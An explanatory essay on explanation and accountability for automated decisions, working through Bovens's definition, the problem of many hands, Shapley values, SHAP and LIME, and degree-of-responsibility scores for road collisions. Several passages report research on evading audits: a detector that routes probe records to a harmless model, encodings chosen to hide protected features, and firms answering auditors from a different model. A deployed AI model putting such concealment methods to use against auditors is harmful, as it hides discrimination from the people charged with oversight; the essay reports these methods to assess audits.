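# Explanation as a basis for accountability in autonomous decisions, and what explanations of each agent's contribution add

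## What accountability asks of an explanation

Accountability through explanation is the idea that people can make someone answer for an automated decision once they know why it came out as it did. Such decisions are now common, and *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) lists loans and mortgages, criminal sentences, medical treatments and the way a car reacts to an object in its path as examples. Researchers have built tools to explain them. A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, so a lender can report how much an applicant's income or payment history moved a credit score. A contribution explanation divides an outcome, typically a collision between several vehicles, among the agents whose actions produced it. An agent can be a person, a firm, a vehicle or a piece of software, as long as it chooses actions that affect the outcome.

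An investigator might work out that one agent contributed 70 per cent of an outcome. Whether that helps to justify the outcome, or a later decision about who must answer for it, depends first on what accountability is, and people use the word loosely.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

Most writers on algorithms borrow a definition of accountability from political science, which Bovens proposed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He was writing about the European Union, which critics repeatedly faulted for accountability deficits. He thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he gave it a narrow meaning. In his definition, an actor is accountable to a forum if it owes that forum both an explanation and a justification of what it did, if the forum can question and judge it, and if it may suffer consequences as a result.

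The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. In practice the actor tells the forum what it did, and the forum then questions the actor and passes judgement. Consequences range from fines and civil remedies to a ruined public career, and they include the forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. The forum need not impose any consequences, but Bovens insists that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is only giving information.

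The narrow meaning excludes much of what people call accountability, mainly transparency. A bank that publishes its scoring formula on a website is being transparent, and that may well help a regulator, but publishing the formula does not bring the bank before a body that can question it.

Johnson accepts most of this, but Bovens describes settled relationships, in which both sides already agree that the actor owes an account. By that definition, a president who denies owing anyone an explanation would not be accountable, which seems wrong. She prefers to call accountability a practice, one that forums can build up by demanding answers before anyone concedes a duty to give them. In her view, algorithmic accountability is still at that early stage, and public debate has held it back by treating the opacity of algorithms as the whole problem. She cites a principle of the Association for Computing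 Machinery, the American professional society for computing, that institutions remain responsible for the decisions of algorithms they use even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached their results.

An explanation of an automated decision therefore provides only part of what accountability requires. It is half of the account that the actor gives, since the actor must also justify its conduct. It gives the forum something to ask about and some evidence to judge by. An explanation of each agent's contribution may also help the forum find the right actor, which a list of input features cannot do. No explanation can create a forum, supply the standard by which it judges, or give it power over anyone.

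*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) reports a common view among followers of Bovens that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The claim that it is necessary seems to conflict with the computing society's principle, but the two are compatible if accountability requires an explanation of the institution's conduct (why it bought the system, how it tested it, why it kept using it) and the algorithm's inner workings matter only so far as they bear on that conduct.

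A very full explanation can also fail to hold anyone accountable. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report that readers admired and bought in large numbers. But it deliberately declined to blame any individual, including the officials who made the key decisions. Critics, including victims' families and a senior adviser to the commission, objected that it had adopted a "no fault" theory of government.

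### One refused loan

An example shows how explanation, justification and contestation differ. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who scores below 620, and its model gives an applicant 580. When the applicant asks why, the bank replies that two missed payments took 50 points off the score.

That reply is an explanation, a factual claim, true or false, about why the score fell. Checking it requires the model and the data, but no opinion about lending.

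The bank must justify refusing a person with a score of 580 separately from explaining it. It might argue that borrowers below 620 default too often, that it applies the same threshold to everybody, and that the law permits it to use payment history. Each justification depends on a commercial, moral or legal standard, and two people who agree on every fact about the score can still disagree about the standard. An accurate explanation can also undermine a justification. If the score fell because of the applicant's postcode, and postcodes in that city correlate with race, the explanation becomes evidence against the bank. Johnson notes that critics already call such discriminatory outcomes in lending algorithmic redlining.

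Contestation is the applicant's attempt to have the refusal reviewed by someone who can change it. If the two missed payments belong to a stranger with the same name, the bank's explanation is still correct, because those entries did lower the score. The applicant needs a reviewer who will remove the entries and recalculate the score. The explanation helps by showing where to look, but an applicant with bank statements could contest the refusal without it. Even with a perfect explanation, an applicant can't get the refusal changed without a reviewer.

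Bovens's definition covers all of this. The forum may question the adequacy of the actor's information, which challenges the explanation, or the legitimacy of the conduct, which challenges the justification, and it may amend the decision. Even so, contestation and accountability can occur separately. The bank may correct the score within a day without anyone there ever answering for the mix-up, or a regulator may fine the bank a year later and leave this applicant's refusal in place.

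### Cause, blame and liability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also distinguishes several senses of "responsible". Causal responsibility concerns past events and requires only a causal relationship between an agent and a consequence. Liability is responsibility for causing harm in violation of the law, and it typically involves fault as well as causation.

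Blameworthiness is a moral notion and does not depend on a statute. Cooper and colleagues take their account of it from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom moral agents are to blame only when they have caused harm through faulty action. A driver who hits a child running out between parked cars has caused the injury, but may not be to blame if they were sober, attentive and driving slowly. A machine cannot be blamed because it is not a moral agent. Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper, had earlier compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the harm, but it has no intentions and so cannot bear moral blame.

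A party can also be liable when nobody would blame it. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society may designate a party as accountable or liable because it has the money to pay, can give explanations, or sits at the top of a hierarchy. In the loan case, a clerk at the credit bureau who merged two files helped to cause the refusal and was perhaps careless. The scoring software also helped to cause it but cannot be blamed. The bank may have been careful throughout and may still have to pay if the law where it operates makes lenders responsible for the data they use.

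A score of each agent's contribution appears to measure causal responsibility, but Thompson's account suggests that it would be a poor measure of blame. He holds that an individual is morally responsible for an outcome if the individual's act or omission was a cause of it (the causal criterion) and if the individual did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion). An agent either meets the causal criterion or does not. Degrees of responsibility come from the volitional criterion, which concerns what the person knew or should have known and what alternatives were realistically open. His example is an oil company executive whose failures contributed less to a spill than the actions of the managers and workers on the rig. If the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, the executive may still be one of the most important causes that an investigator should cite.

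On that view, even a finely graded causal share measures the wrong quantity for ranking people by culpability. Thompson is writing about officials in large organisations, and a court dividing repair bills may reasonably care more about cause than he does. But anyone who treats a causal percentage as a percentage of blame needs an argument for doing so.

### The problem of many hands

Contribution scores are appealing because few outcomes have a single author. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) pointed out that many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He called this the problem of many hands, now the usual name for it.

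Nissenbaum carried the idea over to computing in her 1996 paper *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, where it is one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning programs while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues set out the four levels at which she saw many hands at work:

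- Companies produce software, and inside a company there may be no one who is responsible for every development decision.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and they often add code from outside.
- The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable or fit badly with it.
- Hardware can fail as well, and investigators may struggle to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine or in the interface between the two.

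Machine learning adds contributors at every stage. One group formulates the task and gathers the data, another picks a type of model, developers train many versions and choose one, and others monitor it in use. Many teams start from a model that a large company has already trained, which is also the work of many people. In the loan case, the contributors include the clerk, the bureau, the firm that built the score, the manager who set the threshold at 620 and the officer who sent the letter.

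Part of the problem is that outsiders cannot see who did what. Bovens also observes that committee members often leave before it becomes obvious that their ideas worked badly. Better records would help. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about pre-trained models, and call tracing harms to these models an addressable technical challenge.

Records would not remove the rest of the difficulty. Blame requires causation, knowledge and power in the same person, but organisations spread them across different people. Thompson remarks that the people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. He also examines the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is frequently true in a large organisation, but if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore loosens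 the test of causation. Ordinarily, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Where several acts were each enough to produce the outcome, he counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of the others.

Thompson argues that even after an investigator has given each individual a due share of blame, the harm may exceed the sum of what those individuals did wrong. For example, a series of modest failures can cause a disastrous oil spill.

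Bovens describes four approaches a forum can take to accountability in an organisation. It can hold to account the organisation, its chief on behalf of everyone, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each individual in proportion to their personal contribution. He thinks the individual approach is by far the most morally adequate, and illustrates this with the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It makes a substantial difference whether a person ordered the opening of secret accounts, condoned the deposits as head of finance, or processed data as a statistician.

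"Contribution" in Bovens's sense already includes fault, although his individual approach to accountability seems to leave room for a number attached to each agent. His own model for that approach is a medical disciplinary tribunal, which judges how far a physician's performance met professional standards.

### The Shapley value

Many contribution scores are based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces among its members. The rule applies to a set of *n* players and a function *v* that assigns a worth *v(S)* to every coalition *S*, or group of players that might act together. The empty coalition is worth zero. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when the player joins.

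If all players receive their marginal contributions to the full group, the total can exceed what the group produces, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show in *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides. Suppose the full group produces 1 and every smaller group produces 0. Removing any single player loses everything, so each player's marginal contribution is 1. With three players, the contributions add up to 3, but there is only 1 to share. The same problem arises when three contractors are each correctly blamed for causing the whole of a flood.

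Shapley's answer is to let the players join one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over every order in which they could arrive. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the formula for player *i* as

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all coalitions *S* that contain *i*. The bracket is what *i* adds to the others in *S*. The fraction is the share of all *n*! orders in which exactly those others arrive before *i*, because they can arrive in (|*S*| − 1)! sequences and the players after *i* in (*n* − |*S*|)!.

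Two players are enough to see it work. Player A alone produces 60, player B alone produces 20, and together they produce 100.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 40 |
| B, then A | 80 | 20 |
| Average | 70 | 30 |

A receives 70 and B receives 30. Working separately, they would have produced 80 in total, so cooperation adds 20, which the rule splits evenly.

Mathematicians favour this rule because it is the only one that meets four conditions, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, names as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the worth of the full group. Symmetry gives the same share to two players who add the same amount to every coalition of the others. The null player axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Additivity applies to two games with the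 same players. If an assessor divides the injury costs of a crash and then the property damage, each party's two shares must add up to the share it would get if the total were divided at once. Neyman's own contribution was to show that the axioms determine the shares even when they apply only to the game at hand, its subgames (the same game with some players left out), and what results from adding and subtracting these, so the result does not depend on comparisons with unrelated games.

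The Shapley value works well in some cases of the problem of many hands. If A and B would each have caused the full damage of 100 alone, each can argue that the damage would have happened anyway. The Shapley value assigns 50 to each. If the damage required all three of the agents involved, it assigns a third to each.

However, the efficiency axiom requires Shapley shares to add up to the total, so the calculation cannot include Thompson's remainder, the harm left over once every individual has a due portion of blame. If the analyst leaves the road designer or the software supplier off the list of players, the calculation divides the whole damage among the parties on the list.

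Someone also has to specify the function *v*, including what B would have produced alone. In an accident, that figure is a claim about events that never took place. Raising B's solo figure from 20 to 40 lowers A's share from 70 to 60. The axioms leave out duties, knowledge, intentions and rules, so the arithmetic is the same whether the 100 is profit or damage, and whether A broke the law or kept it.

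### The claim under test

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the Shapley value to road collisions, calculating a "degree of responsibility" for each vehicle from what the vehicles could have done differently. They write that it serves as "a basis to explain and justify future decisions". The introduction makes this claim twice more, calling the basis "auditable" once and "sound" once, and both times includes decisions that humans might make. They acknowledge that the score leaves out conventional norms and the letter of the law, which they would like to build into a later version.

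The "explain" half of the claim is easier to accept, provided the calculation rests on a fair model of the crash. "Justify" is harder because it may refer to the original decision, such as a driver's choice to make a U-turn in front of a motorcycle, or to a later decision about who must answer for the collision, such as which insurer pays, whether a regulator fines the carmaker, or whose software an engineer must correct. The words "future" and "subsequent" suggest that Niu and colleagues mean later decisions, but someone reading the phrase in an abstract could easily think it refers to the original one.

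The two readings need different support. Someone justifying the U-turn must show that it was permissible given what the driver could see and what the rules of the road allowed. The share was computed after the crash, so it was not one of the driver's reasons for turning. The regulator can cite the share as evidence to justify the fine, but must also name the rule that sets a fine for a share of that size.

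## Explaining a decision by its input features

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls the Shapley value the de facto standard for feature attribution as well (XAI means explainable AI). Here the players are the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and debt, and the amount divided among them is the model's output. Inputs are not agents, but agents' contribution scores rely on the same arithmetic, and researchers have spent years looking for its weak points.

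### How SHAP divides a score

The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output over a reference population. It then adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's effect can depend on which features were added before it, so SHAP averages its effect over every order, using the formula from the previous section.

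The calculation needs a value for each subset of features. For a subset *S*, Lundberg and Lee use

$$v(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

where *f* is the model, *X* is a person drawn from the reference population and *x* is the applicant. In words, *v(S)* is the average output among people who share the applicant's values for the features in *S*. The empty subset gives the base value and the full set gives the applicant's actual output. Only differences between these values enter the formula, so it does not matter that the empty subset starts above zero.

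Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, and the bank refuses anyone below 0.35. The model uses two features, and for one applicant the values are:

| Features in the calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.45 |
| Debt | 0.40 |
| Income and debt | 0.30 |

If income comes first, it lowers the score by 0.05 and debt lowers it by a further 0.15. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 0.10 and income lowers it by another 0.10. Averaging the two orders gives −0.075 for income and −0.125 for debt. These add up to −0.20, the difference between this applicant's 0.30 and the average of 0.50.

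Lundberg and Lee call this exact fit local accuracy. They proved that among methods that express an explanation as a sum of one effect per feature, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that a missing feature receives zero attribution. The second is that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

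The bank can now tell the applicant that debt counted for more than income. As in the earlier loan example, this explanation would still be true if the data were wrong. The calculation does not use the threshold of 0.35. If the bank had set the threshold at 0.25, the applicant would have got the loan, and the two numbers would have been the same. The numbers also don't identify the credit bureau that supplied the debt figure or the manager who picked the threshold, the parties a forum would want to question.

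LIME, an older method, produces a similar-looking list in a different way. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the complex model, and fits the linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients then serve as the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that this procedure returns Shapley values under one specific weighting. LIME's usual weighting is a rule of thumb that does not produce Shapley values, so its coefficients need not add up to the score.

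### Filling in a missing feature

A model that expects both income and debt cannot run on income alone, so the software has to put something in the empty field. Lundberg and Lee's definition calls for people who resemble the applicant on the features already in the calculation, but such people may be scarce in the data, and they offer the assumption that features are independent as an optional shortcut. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues sort the options in current use, of which these are the main ones:

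| What fills the empty field | Consequence |
|---|---|
| One fixed value, such as zero or the mean | Quick to compute, but very sensitive to the value |
| Values from random people in the data | Can combine values that never occur together |
| Values from people who match the applicant on the other features | Keeps real correlations, but is hard to estimate with many features |
| Values from people who received a particular output | Turns the attribution into a comparison with those people |

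The choice matters most when features are correlated. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the extreme case of a model that adds two yes-or-no features that always match. To evaluate the first feature alone, the random-people method averages over both "yes" and "no" for the second, although one of those answers never occurs with the first feature's actual value.

The effect is easier to see if the model uses only one of the matching features. Suppose a lender's model scores people from one district at 0.40 and everyone else at 0.60. Half the population lives in the district, and everyone there, but nobody elsewhere, belongs to an ethnic minority. The model has a field for ethnicity but doesn't use it. For an applicant from the district, filling in withheld values from random people gives −0.10 to the district and zero to ethnicity. Filling them in from matching people gives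 −0.05 to each, because ethnicity predicts the low score as well as the district does.

Both answers follow correctly from their definitions. Researchers call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) cites earlier work showing that the conditional version can give large attributions to completely irrelevant features. An engineer tracing the formula would agree that ethnicity is irrelevant here, but a regulator investigating redlining might not. A lender free to choose between the definitions can report zero for ethnicity without misstating anything.

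### Compared with whom?

The reference population is a separate choice. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[X_i])$$

which is the feature's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the reference average. Imagine a model in which each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score and each extra 1,000 of debt takes 0.01 away. The applicant earns 30,000 and owes 20,000.

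| Reference group | Average income | Average debt | Income's attribution | Debt's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35,000 | 10,000 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Approved applicants | 50,000 | 8,000 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

The main reason for the low score is debt in the first row and income in the second, and both rows add up perfectly. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show the same thing in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, using a toy dataset with two population groups. When they kept the model and the person fixed but switched the reference from the person's own group to the whole dataset, almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other.

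Recent work on credit makes the choice of comparison more explicit but does not settle it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) derives candidate reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with several people who passed and averaging the results. It warns that attributions can add up exactly without showing that the bank chose an appropriate comparison. They also may not identify the field to name in the refusal notice. If the calculation treats all the data on revolving credit as one block, a large attribution to that block could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would respond to each differently.

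### Conflicting answers

Different methods often explain the same decision differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

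They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains records of American criminal defendants and scores for their risk of reoffending. Even with only seven features to rank, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German loan applications with 20 features, and still more on news text. But on images cut into large patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches almost identically.

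Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. A gradient method measures how steeply the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP explains the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference group. But users rarely treat the results as answers to different questions. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that their explanations agree more. That would reduce some of the confusion, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

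Even a bank that always uses SHAP with the same settings may not get a stable answer. Exact SHAP values require the value of every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets, so most software uses a sample of them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran the same method on the same trained model and the same applicant, whom the model had refused with high confidence. In one run the top three features were the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In the other they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

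Hwang and colleagues found such variation across several datasets and kinds of model, using 100 reference records per run, a common sample size in SHAP's tutorials. Two sets of attributions were often close on a standard distance measure even when the top features had changed places. Summarising the reference data into clusters reduced the variation, but could move the explanations away from those computed on the full data. The bank could also fix the random seed. Alice would then get the same explanation every time she asked, but only because the bank had picked one of the possible explanations in advance.

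Retraining the model is another source of instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, considers a credit model that uses two strongly correlated features, annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. According to the paper, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, and the debt ratio first in the rest. The paper's theorem is that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and still put one feature above the other.

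The proof seems sound, but it covers rankings of overall importance across many people, whereas a refused applicant gets an explanation of one score. The even split also assumes that the two features are interchangeable. If one carries more information, the ranking will flip less often. Caraker and colleagues report instability of this kind in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging over 25 or more models and reporting ties, which suits a researcher who wants to know what matters in the data but suits Alice less well, because only one of those models refused her.

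There is also no agreed test for choosing between rival explanations. Researchers often test faithfulness by removing the supposedly important features in order and measuring how quickly the model's confidence falls. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues applied this and other measures to eight versions of the Shapley value, and no version did best on all of them. The measures also did not predict which explanations fraud analysts would find clear or useful.

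### What an attribution implies about changing the score

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that an applicant who learns that income lowered her score by 0.075 cannot safely infer that a higher income would raise it, though she will probably draw that conclusion.

Their theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that the two properties cannot coexist, which is a misreading.)

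Suppose a model's score depends only on income, the applicant earns 30,000 and scores 0.30, and the average score is 0.50. By completeness, income's attribution must be −0.20. Between 28,000 and 32,000, the score could rise with income in one model and fall in another. Both models can still give 0.30 at 30,000 and average 0.50, because their scores at other incomes can be adjusted. The applicant's attribution is −0.20 under either model, but a pay rise to 32,000 would help her under the first and hurt her under the second.

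Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works with many features, for any local behaviour and any attribution, as long as the model is flexible enough and some of the reference data lie outside the range in question. They put the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the first is present. For every such test,

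$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the model altogether already achieves equality.

This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for the models a bank trains. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably.

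The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods recover exactly, so a bank with a simple linear scorecard can largely ignore it. With a more complex model, the bank can test whether the output depends on an applicant's income by changing the income and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough repeated runs will reveal whether an output depends on a feature, if there is a limit to how sharply the output can change. In their example, though, checking ten features for small effects takes about 20,000 runs to detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time.

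### Models built to look fair

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could deliberately hide blatant discrimination from both methods by exploiting the step in which the software fills in or alters features. This works because the resulting records often look unlike those of any real person.

Their construction has three parts. One model discriminates, for instance by labelling defendants high-risk if and only if they are African-American. A second model bases its output on a harmless feature. A detector, trained to tell real records from altered ones, sends real records to the discriminating model and altered records to the harmless one. The discriminating model therefore decides real people's cases, but LIME and SHAP mostly probe the harmless model because they rely on altered records.

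On COMPAS, the attack moved the top LIME attribution from race to an irrelevant feature for every defendant in the test data. It also fooled LIME in every case in a dataset about crime in American communities, and for 91 per cent of the German loan applicants, where the hidden feature was gender. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP. When the harmless model used one feature, the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84 per cent of COMPAS cases, 85 per cent of the German cases and all of the community cases. With two harmless features, it succeeded in 67 per cent of COMPAS cases. Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's partial resistance to local accuracy, which tends to spread the attribution over several features.

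On held-out data, the model disguised against SHAP matched the original discriminating model 91 per cent of the time for COMPAS but only 75 per cent for the community data, so a company using it would lose some of the discrimination it wanted to hide. *SHLIME* (2025) revisits the COMPAS test and tries to counter the attack by combining LIME with SHAP.

A company may not need a hidden detector to mislead an auditor. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) considers a vendor who prepares the data and trains the model, and an auditor who can only run SHAP on the result. Attributions depend on how the vendor encodes each feature, for example whether age is a number or a set of brackets. The vendor can therefore search for an encoding that moves a protected feature down the ranking. Because grouping values into brackets is ordinary data preparation, bad faith would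 be much harder to prove than with a hidden detector.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues built a general argument on findings of this kind. In what they call a cooperative context, such as a team debugging its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. A bank and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial context, where the bank produces the explanation and expects the applicant to use it against the bank.

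The next step in the argument is that the bank chooses the explanation method and its settings, the reference data, and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the same medical data. The two agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. A complex model usually has no single true reason for a decision that anyone could check the explanation against. The bank can therefore pick whichever plausible explanation is hardest to challenge, without lying or tampering with any software.

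An outside examiner can check that the bank's explanations match its model only if she can submit cases to the model and see the results. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner with that access no longer needs the explanations, because she can look for discrimination directly by comparing the decisions for different groups on data she chooses.

They accept that attributions are useful for debugging and scientific research, where the parties share a goal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes a similarly modest view, treating explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. An engineer who finds an applicant's account number among the top features has probably found a bug, and can confirm it in minutes by changing the number and rerunning the model. The attribution only has to suggest where to look, so occasional errors don't matter much.

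Defenders of attribution can extend this reply to audits, provided that the auditor chooses the method and the reference data. That would remove much of the bank's discretion, but the bank would still control the model and the encoding. An auditor who finds race near the top of the list has a lead, but not finding it there shows little, since Slack and colleagues obtained that result from models that decided on race alone.

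Direct testing also has a weakness, which Bordt and colleagues' argument does not address. A company that recognises the regulator's queries can answer them from a different model. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study this cheating in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* and find that an auditor cannot prevent it by checking the answers against a public dataset, because the company can consult the same data. An auditor with private knowledge of the correct answers can limit how much unfairness the company can hide. The auditor also needs some assurance that the tested model is the one that refused the applicant, which a feature attribution cannot provide.

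## Explaining an outcome by the agents that took part

A feature attribution explains the output of one model, but a collision between two cars doesn't result from a single model's output. An investigator who knows why each car was travelling at its speed still doesn't know how the two choices combined to produce the crash. Researchers designed contribution explanations to explain this combined effect.

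Niu and colleagues calculate a degree of responsibility (DoR) for road collisions. Its definition is explicit enough to check by hand, which makes it a useful example to work through. Crash investigations take a lot of human labour and often require detailed knowledge of the setting, so Niu and colleagues wanted an automatic way to identify the agents whose actions mattered. The aim was to let people prevent the next crash, for instance by correcting a flawed control algorithm or writing a new safety rule.

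### From a recorded crash to a score

Niu and colleagues base the calculation on a multi-agent Markov decision process, in which all the agents choose an action at each stage and their joint action sets the probabilities of the next state. Their example is a two-lane road divided into eight cells, with four vehicles. A state lists the cells that the vehicles occupy, and it is unsafe if two vehicles share a cell. The model never returns to a safe state after a crash.

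The investigator also has one recorded path, the sequence of states and actions that ended in the collision. A single path shows what happened, but not how the other drivers would have reacted if one of them had braked sooner. Niu and colleagues get round this by constructing hypothetical versions of the event, one for every stage and every possible coalition of agents. Each version follows the same rules:

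1. All agents begin the chosen stage where the recorded path had put them.
2. At that stage, the members of the coalition switch to a safe policy, meaning the policy that makes a crash as unlikely as possible.
3. The agents outside the coalition repeat what they actually did at that stage.
4. From the next stage onwards, everyone follows a safe policy, including the agents outside the coalition.

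The first rule excludes an agent's earlier actions from the comparison, and the last rule excludes everyone's later actions, leaving only the effect of the actions taken at one stage.

Let $p_t(Y)$ be the probability of a crash when coalition $Y$ switches at stage $t$. With an empty coalition, everybody repeats their recorded actions at that stage and acts safely afterwards. The benefit of having $Y$ act safely, summed over the $T$ stages of the path, is

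$$r(Y)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[p_t(\varnothing)-p_t(Y)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value divides the benefit for the full group among the agents. If agent $i$'s share is $\phi_i$, normalising the shares so that they add up to 1 gives

$$\mathrm{DoR}_i=\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_n}$$

Niu and colleagues use the crash probabilities instead of the reductions, but the scores are the same because the minus signs cancel. The weights printed in their formula are not the standard Shapley weights, which may be a mistake. The calculations below use the standard weights.

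No agent can receive a negative score, because adding an agent to a coalition never makes the coalition do worse. The added agent could always repeat its recorded action.

The benefit at each stage is the amount by which the agents' actual moves raised the lowest crash probability they could still achieve. If four vehicles could still be certain of avoiding a crash before a given stage, and their moves at that stage raised the lowest achievable probability to 30 per cent, the stage adds 0.3 to the total that the Shapley value divides.

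### Two cars

Suppose two cars, A and B, collide and only one stage mattered. The table gives the probability of a crash under each combination of actions, followed by the resulting scores.

| Situation | Neither acts safely | Only A does | Only B does | Both do | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either car could have prevented the crash | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both cars had to act to prevent it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
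| Both together could only make it slightly less likely | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing would have helped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |

In the first row, whichever car switches first removes the whole risk and the second adds nothing. Each car therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of 0.5. In the second row, the first car to switch has no effect and the second removes the whole risk, so the average is again 0.5. In the third row, each car lowers the probability by 0.05 in either order, so its share is 0.05, which becomes 0.5 when divided by the total of 0.1.

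Someone deciding who should answer for these crashes would want to tell them apart. In the first, each driver could have prevented the collision alone. In the second, a driver who braked alone would still have crashed, which is a serious point in that driver's defence. In the third, the crash would have happened nine times out of ten even if both drivers had driven perfectly.

Using a different rule from Shapley's would not distinguish the three cases. The two cars are interchangeable in each case, so any rule that treats identical agents alike and makes the scores add up to 1 must give each car 0.5.

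Normalisation can be more misleading when the cars are not interchangeable. Suppose B could not have made the crash less likely, and A could have cut its probability from 1 to 0.99. A's share and the total are both 0.01, so A's score is 1. A reader who sees a score of 1 for A and 0 for B will probably conclude that A caused an avoidable crash, when it was almost unavoidable.

In the last row, both shares are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. A sensible program would report that no agent could have changed the outcome. The tool proposed in *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) to explain the behaviour of teams of learning agents instead gives every agent an equal share when the attributions total zero. Two drivers who could not have changed the outcome would then each appear to have contributed half.

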